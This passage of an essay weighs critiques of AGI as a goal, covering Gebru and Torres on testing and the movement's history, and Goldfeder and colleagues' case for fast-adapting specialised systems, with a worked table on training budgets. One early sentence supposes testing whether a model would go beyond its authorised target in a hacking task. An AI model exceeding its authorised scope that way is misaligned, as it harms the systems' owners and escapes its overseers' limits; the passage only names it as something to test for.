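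Developers can test a finished system even if the goal behind it is undefined. OpenAI, for example, could test whether GPT-6 Astra would go beyond its authorised target in a hacking task, whatever anyone thought about AGI. Testers can check a general system for particular uses and dangers, but not for every use, because customers will think of new ones after the release. A hospital might buy an assistant for writing letters and find a year later that its nurses were using it to work out children's doses, which nobody had tested. Gebru and Torres are right that no test could show a general system to be safe for everything, but that doesn't make testing pointless.

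As a remedy, they propose building well-defined systems with a limited scope, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Such systems are easier to test, but they would not meet the small, unforeseen needs that a general system could. A compromise would be to build general systems but sell them only for tested uses, much as a medical regulator approves a drug for particular illnesses. But doctors also prescribe drugs for other illnesses, and people would likewise use general systems for untested purposes.

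Gebru and Torres also trace the goal of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement, by way of transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology. This history could help explain why some people treat the goal as beyond question. It can't show whether AGI would be useful or dangerous, because a goal can be good or bad regardless of people's reasons for wanting it.

### Fast adaptation as a better aim

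Someone could understand the definition of AGI and still not want it. Amodei expects AI to eliminate half of white-collar jobs within five years. On a World Economic Forum podcast, he says it will help cure cancer but also speaks of "immense and grave risks". A person who thinks the harms would outweigh the benefits objects to AGI being built at all, and a more precise definition would not answer that objection.

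Goldfeder and colleagues object instead that aiming for generality will produce worse AI. They would aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can adapt to beat people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They say this is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, except that they refuse to call it general and don't want to use people as the benchmark.

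Goldfeder and colleagues argue mainly from limited resources. A system that divides its capacity among unrelated tasks will do worse at each than one that specialises in it, and training on conflicting tasks can harm performance, which researchers call negative transfer. AlphaFold did so well because its designers concentrated on proteins. Goldfeder and colleagues think it very unlikely that a system trained both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry would beat a specialist at either. They see support for this in models that send different queries to different subsets of their parameters, which looks like specialisation inside a supposedly general system.

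How much this matters depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose 10 units of training bring a system to 50% on a task, and every further 10 units halve its remaining errors. With a total budget of 20 units, there are several options:

| How the 20 units are spent | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist in task A | 75% | 0% |
| Two specialists with 10 units each | 50% | 50% |
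| One generalist, if the tasks have nothing in common | 50% | 50% |
| One generalist, if 10 units of training count towards both tasks | 65% | 65% |

In the last row, the generalist puts 10 units into what the tasks share and 5 into each task separately, so each task benefits from 15. It does worse than the specialist at task A, but better than two specialists that together use the same number of units.

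Working with proteins and doing laundry presumably have very little in common, but contracts, computer code and medical notes share a good deal of language and reasoning, and the same language models are useful for all of them. Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, but this doesn't show that training on one subject helps with another, because larger models could simply be better at everything. A fair test would give several systems equal budgets, train some on one subject and others on many, and compare them on each subject.

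The proposed replacement is also less modest than it sounds, since it covers every task people can do and others beyond AGI's scope. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that it is more feasible because the system has to be able to learn any of these tasks, not to have mastered them all at once. Similarly, a school-leaver can become a surgeon or an airline pilot without being able to do both jobs. This is an advantage over definitions that require every skill from the start, but much less of one over ARC Prize's, which is already based on how efficiently a system can acquire any human skill.

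Learning speed is also hard to measure. A system that learns a job in an hour on 1,000 chips might need weeks on one, and it might use a million examples in that hour where a person would need ten. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open what makes a task useful. They mention economic value and agreement in society as possible criteria, but someone would still have to decide which tasks count, which is also a problem with the definition in OpenAI's charter.

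For jobs that need several skills, developers who had given up on AGI as a goal would combine specialized AI systems into a larger one and engineer the coordination between them. If such combinations could handle most of the work people do, the developers would still have built something very close to a patchwork AGI.
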